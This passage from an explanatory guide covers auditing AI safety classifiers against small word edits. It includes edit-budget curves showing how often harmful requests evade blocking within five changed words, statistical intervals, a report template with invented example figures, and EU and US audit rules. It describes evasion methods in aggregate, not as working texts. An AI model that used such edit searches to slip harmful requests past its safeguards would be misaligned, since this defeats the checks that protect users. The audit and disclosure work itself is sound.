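| Score before → after | Flip at a threshold of 0.5? | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 → 0.85 | no | 0.021 |
| 0.55 → 0.45 | yes | 0.007 |

The edit that doesn't flip the verdict has about three times the divergence of the one that does. It still uses up a good part of the margin, lowering the score from 0.95 to 0.85 (2.94 to 1.73 in log-odds). Two more edits with the same effect in log-odds would lower the score to 0.63 and then to 0.34, which is below the threshold. If the operator blocks only at 0.9 or above, the first edit is enough to flip the verdict.

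Yang and colleagues found a real case of such a hidden shift. They gave language models 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, asked for each person's profession, and swapped the gendered words. For the larger of two Qwen models, the swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did. To measure the direction of the effect, they fitted

change in log-odds of "professor" = β · d + error

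where d is +1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made them male. The estimate of β was about −0.5, so making a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by half a unit. Most biographies were so far from the threshold that this rarely changed the answer.

On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the flip rate no longer showed a significant effect for the smaller Qwen model (p = 0.093), but the divergence still did (p = 0.00002). An auditor testing whether a classifier reacts to something should therefore compare scores when they are available. Flip rates better measure the effect on users, because a score shift that never crosses the threshold doesn't change which messages are blocked. Some services return only a verdict, and the auditor then needs more texts to detect small effects.

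When an audit tests many kinds of edit, some will look significant by chance. At the usual 5% level, 120 tests of edits with no effect would give about six false positives. Yang and colleagues ran 120 tests on one medical dataset, in groups of 12, and divided the 5% threshold by 12 in each group. Only five results remained significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model.

### A worked report

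Suppose the audit takes the 200 correctly blocked texts from the earlier example and looks for ways to stop each one being blocked by changing up to five words. It counts an edit only if labellers confirm that the edited text is still harmful. The shortest such edit changes one word in 10 texts, two in 14, three in 16, four in 10 and five in 10. The search finds no such edit for the other 140.

| Changed words | Texts that first flip here | Flipped so far | Share of the 200 |
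|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 5% |
| 2 | 14 | 24 | 12% |
| 3 | 16 | 40 | 20% |
| 4 | 10 | 50 | 25% |
| 5 | 10 | 60 | 30% |

The last column is the edit-budget curve, the share of texts that can evade the classifier within a given number of changed words. Each share is a minimum, because a better search might flip more texts or flip them with fewer changed words. Including the 50 harmful texts that passed unedited, 110 of the original 250 (44%) get through with at most five changed words.

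The 140 remaining texts are unresolved, and the report shouldn't describe them as robust. The search covered only edits of up to five words, so these texts may flip at six words, at twenty or never.

The median edit size is "more than five words". If the auditor ranks the 200 texts by the size of the shortest edit found, the middle of the ranking falls among the 140 unresolved texts. The exact edit sizes for those texts don't affect the median, so it is safer than an average.

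An average requires a number for every text, and the 140 unresolved texts have none. Leaving them out gives an average of 2.9 words, which describes only the texts that were easiest to flip. If the developer then fixed every weakness except the ten one-word flips, the average would fall to 1.0, suggesting that the classifier had become easier to evade even though the number of evasions had fallen from 60 to 10. Assigning a size to the unresolved texts makes the average depend on the size chosen. It is 5.1 words if each counts as six, and 14.9 if each counts as twenty.

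The curve is a simple count only if every search went all the way to five words. Suppose 30 of the 140 searches broke off after three words because of a server fault. Of the 160 texts that hadn't flipped by then, only 130 got a full search, and 20 of those flipped at four or five words. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early, multiplies the shares that remain unflipped:

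0.80 × 110/130 = 0.68

The estimated share of evasions within five words is then 32% instead of 30%. This assumes that the 30 interrupted texts would have flipped about as often as the others, which may not be true if the searches stopped because those texts were unusually long.

### How the plausibility rule changes the curve

The auditor can repeat the search on the same 200 texts under stricter rules. In this continuation of the example, each rule adds a requirement to the one above it:

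| Rule for the edited text | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | 5 words | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still makes the same harmful request | 5% | 12% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 140 |
| Also grammatical | 2% | 6% | 11% | 15% | 18% | 164 |
| Also uses only listed synonyms | 1% | 3% | 5% | 6% | 7% | 186 |

No curve for a stricter rule rises above the curve for a looser one, as the inequality for plausibility rules requires. But real searches are imperfect, so a strict search may turn up an edit that the loose search missed. The auditor should then add that edit to the loose results too.

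Averaging the number of words changed over only the flipped texts is misleading, as it was in the tests by Morris and colleagues. The average falls from 3.1 words under the grammar rule to 2.9 under the synonym rule, even though evasion is harder under the synonym rule.

Reporting only the bottom row would make the classifier look four times as hard to evade as the top row does. For evasion, the top row should usually be the main result, because text meant to evade a classifier doesn't have to be well written.

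### Intervals for related texts

The 200 texts may be less varied than their number suggests. Suppose the auditor wrote five versions of each of 40 requests. If one version flips, its siblings probably flip too, so five versions provide less evidence than five unrelated texts would. A standard correction divides the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where m is the number of texts per request and ρ is the correlation between texts from the same request. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.4, the divisor is 2.6, and the 200 texts are worth about 77 independent ones. These are the 95% intervals for the curve, using Wilson's formula for a percentage:

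| Changed words | Share flipped | Treating all 200 as independent | Allowing for the 40 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3–9% | 2–12% |
| 2 | 12% | 8–17% | 6–21% |
| 3 | 20% | 15–26% | 13–30% |
| 4 | 25% | 20–31% | 17–36% |
| 5 | 30% | 24–37% | 21–41% |

With real data, the auditor can use a clustered bootstrap instead of guessing ρ. It repeatedly draws whole requests at random, each with all its texts, and recalculates the curve each time. Each cluster must be one unit of whatever the edit changed. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's study, that would have meant drawing from the 58 requests instead of the 589 agent runs.

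Neither kind of interval covers labeling mistakes or flips that the search missed. These errors can each be larger than the sampling error, so the report should describe them separately.

### A one-page template

The right-hand column continues the worked example with invented figures. An auditor can replace them line by line.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Name, version, test dates; threshold 0.5; one run per text |
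| Policy and labels | Policy version; three labellers, unanimous; 18 disputed texts set aside |
| Sample | 250 harmful and 300 harmless texts; how the auditor chose them; number of underlying requests |
| Errors before any edit | 50 of 250 harmful texts allowed; 12 of 300 harmless texts blocked |
| Allowed edits and distance | Replace, insert or delete up to five words; size is the number of changed words |
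| Plausibility rule | Evasion: still makes the same request. False alarms and relief: an ordinary user could have written it |
| Search | Methods used; at most 2,000 classifier runs per text; reason each failed search ended |
| Confirmation | 20 reruns per flip; counted if at least 18 agree |
| Baselines | Unchanged text 0.2%; extra space 0.5%; one paraphrase of equal length 3% |
| Evasion at 1 to 5 words | 5, 12, 20, 25 and 30%; clustered interval at five words 21–41% |
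| Unresolved | 140 of 200, all after the full search |
| False alarms at 1 to 5 words | 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8% of 288 harmless texts; interval |
| Relief within five words | 9 of 12 |
| Matched pairs | Both verdicts right in 84% of 100 pairs |
| Disputed edits | Evasion at five words is 33% if all disputed edits count as harmful |
| Independence | Who paid; other business with the developer; who could change the report |
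| Withheld material | Evading texts and search logs; who holds them; hash of the file |

The baseline row shows how often a single attempt flips a verdict, so its 3% isn't directly comparable with the 30% from a search with 2,000 attempts. The report should also give separate results for each important language and policy category that has enough texts to support a rate.

### What to publish and what to give the developer

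Auditors can publish the completed template because it shows how large the problem is without giving anyone a working evasion. The evading texts, the search logs and the list of words that moved the score should go only to the developer and to a regulator with the power to demand them. Examples of false alarms are usually safe to publish because the text is harmless both before and after the edit. These examples also help outsiders judge whether the plausibility rule was reasonable.

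Whether to publish detailed rates by category is harder to decide, because both buyers and attackers can use them to find where the classifier is weak. An auditor could publish rates for broad categories immediately and for finer ones after the developer has fixed the worst weaknesses, with a deadline agreed beforehand so that the developer can't postpone publication indefinitely.

Withholding the texts makes the result harder to check. Publishing a hash of the file helps, because a regulator who later receives the file can confirm that nobody changed it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger could release all their rewrites and 489,000 verdicts, partly because they reworded ordinary user requests.

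The developer also shouldn't receive every evading text. If it trains on all 60, it may fix those wordings and little else, and the new version would then score perfectly on the same texts. The auditor can hand over the evasions from half the underlying requests and keep the rest for a retest. As with HaloGuard's pairs, related texts have to stay on the same side of the split.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that readers of any AI audit need to know its scope, limits and material findings, as well as the auditor's commercial ties to the developer. Desai gives the example of a firm that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers may mistake for a wider endorsement. In an edit audit, a narrow scope could mean a small search budget or a strict synonym list. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and so stands to gain from stricter requirements,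 but the point about scope still holds.

### What current rules ask for

European rules require some figures on moderation errors, but none on how edits to content change moderation decisions. Under Article 15 of the Digital Services Act, online services that moderate content automatically must describe the system, its purposes and its safeguards in their transparency reports, and give indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out common templates for these reports, including a part on automated moderation and its accuracy. The European Commission says the templates have applied since 1 July 2025. Very large platforms report twice a year and most other services once.

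A useless filter can have a high accuracy figure. In the Bluesky study described earlier, people found violations in 2.7% of randomly chosen posts, so a filter that allowed everything would have been 97.3% accurate. Separate rates for wrongful removals and missed violations would still cover only the posts as people wrote them. A platform could report both rates correctly even if 30% of the violations it caught would have passed with five words changed. Article 42 of the Act requires very large platforms to break down their accuracy indicators by official EU language, which is more relevant to the evidence on translation.

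Article 92 of the EU's AI Act (2024) lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to a model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026. A small classifier that only detects hate speech would probably not count as a general-purpose model. But if a provider relies on a filter to keep a powerful model from causing serious harm, the Commission could plausibly examine the filter when evaluating that model. The Act doesn't prescribe an edit-budget curve or any similar measure.

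In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made voluntary commitments. They agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism when the companies signed the accord in September.

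Desai points out that the accord also does not specify who may act as an auditor or what independence requires. The controls The Jerusalem Post describes are meant to monitor models' alignment and keep the models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, which is a different task from screening users' requests. Whether any of the six audits measures how easily an edit flips a safety classifier will therefore depend largely on the scope each company agrees with its auditor.
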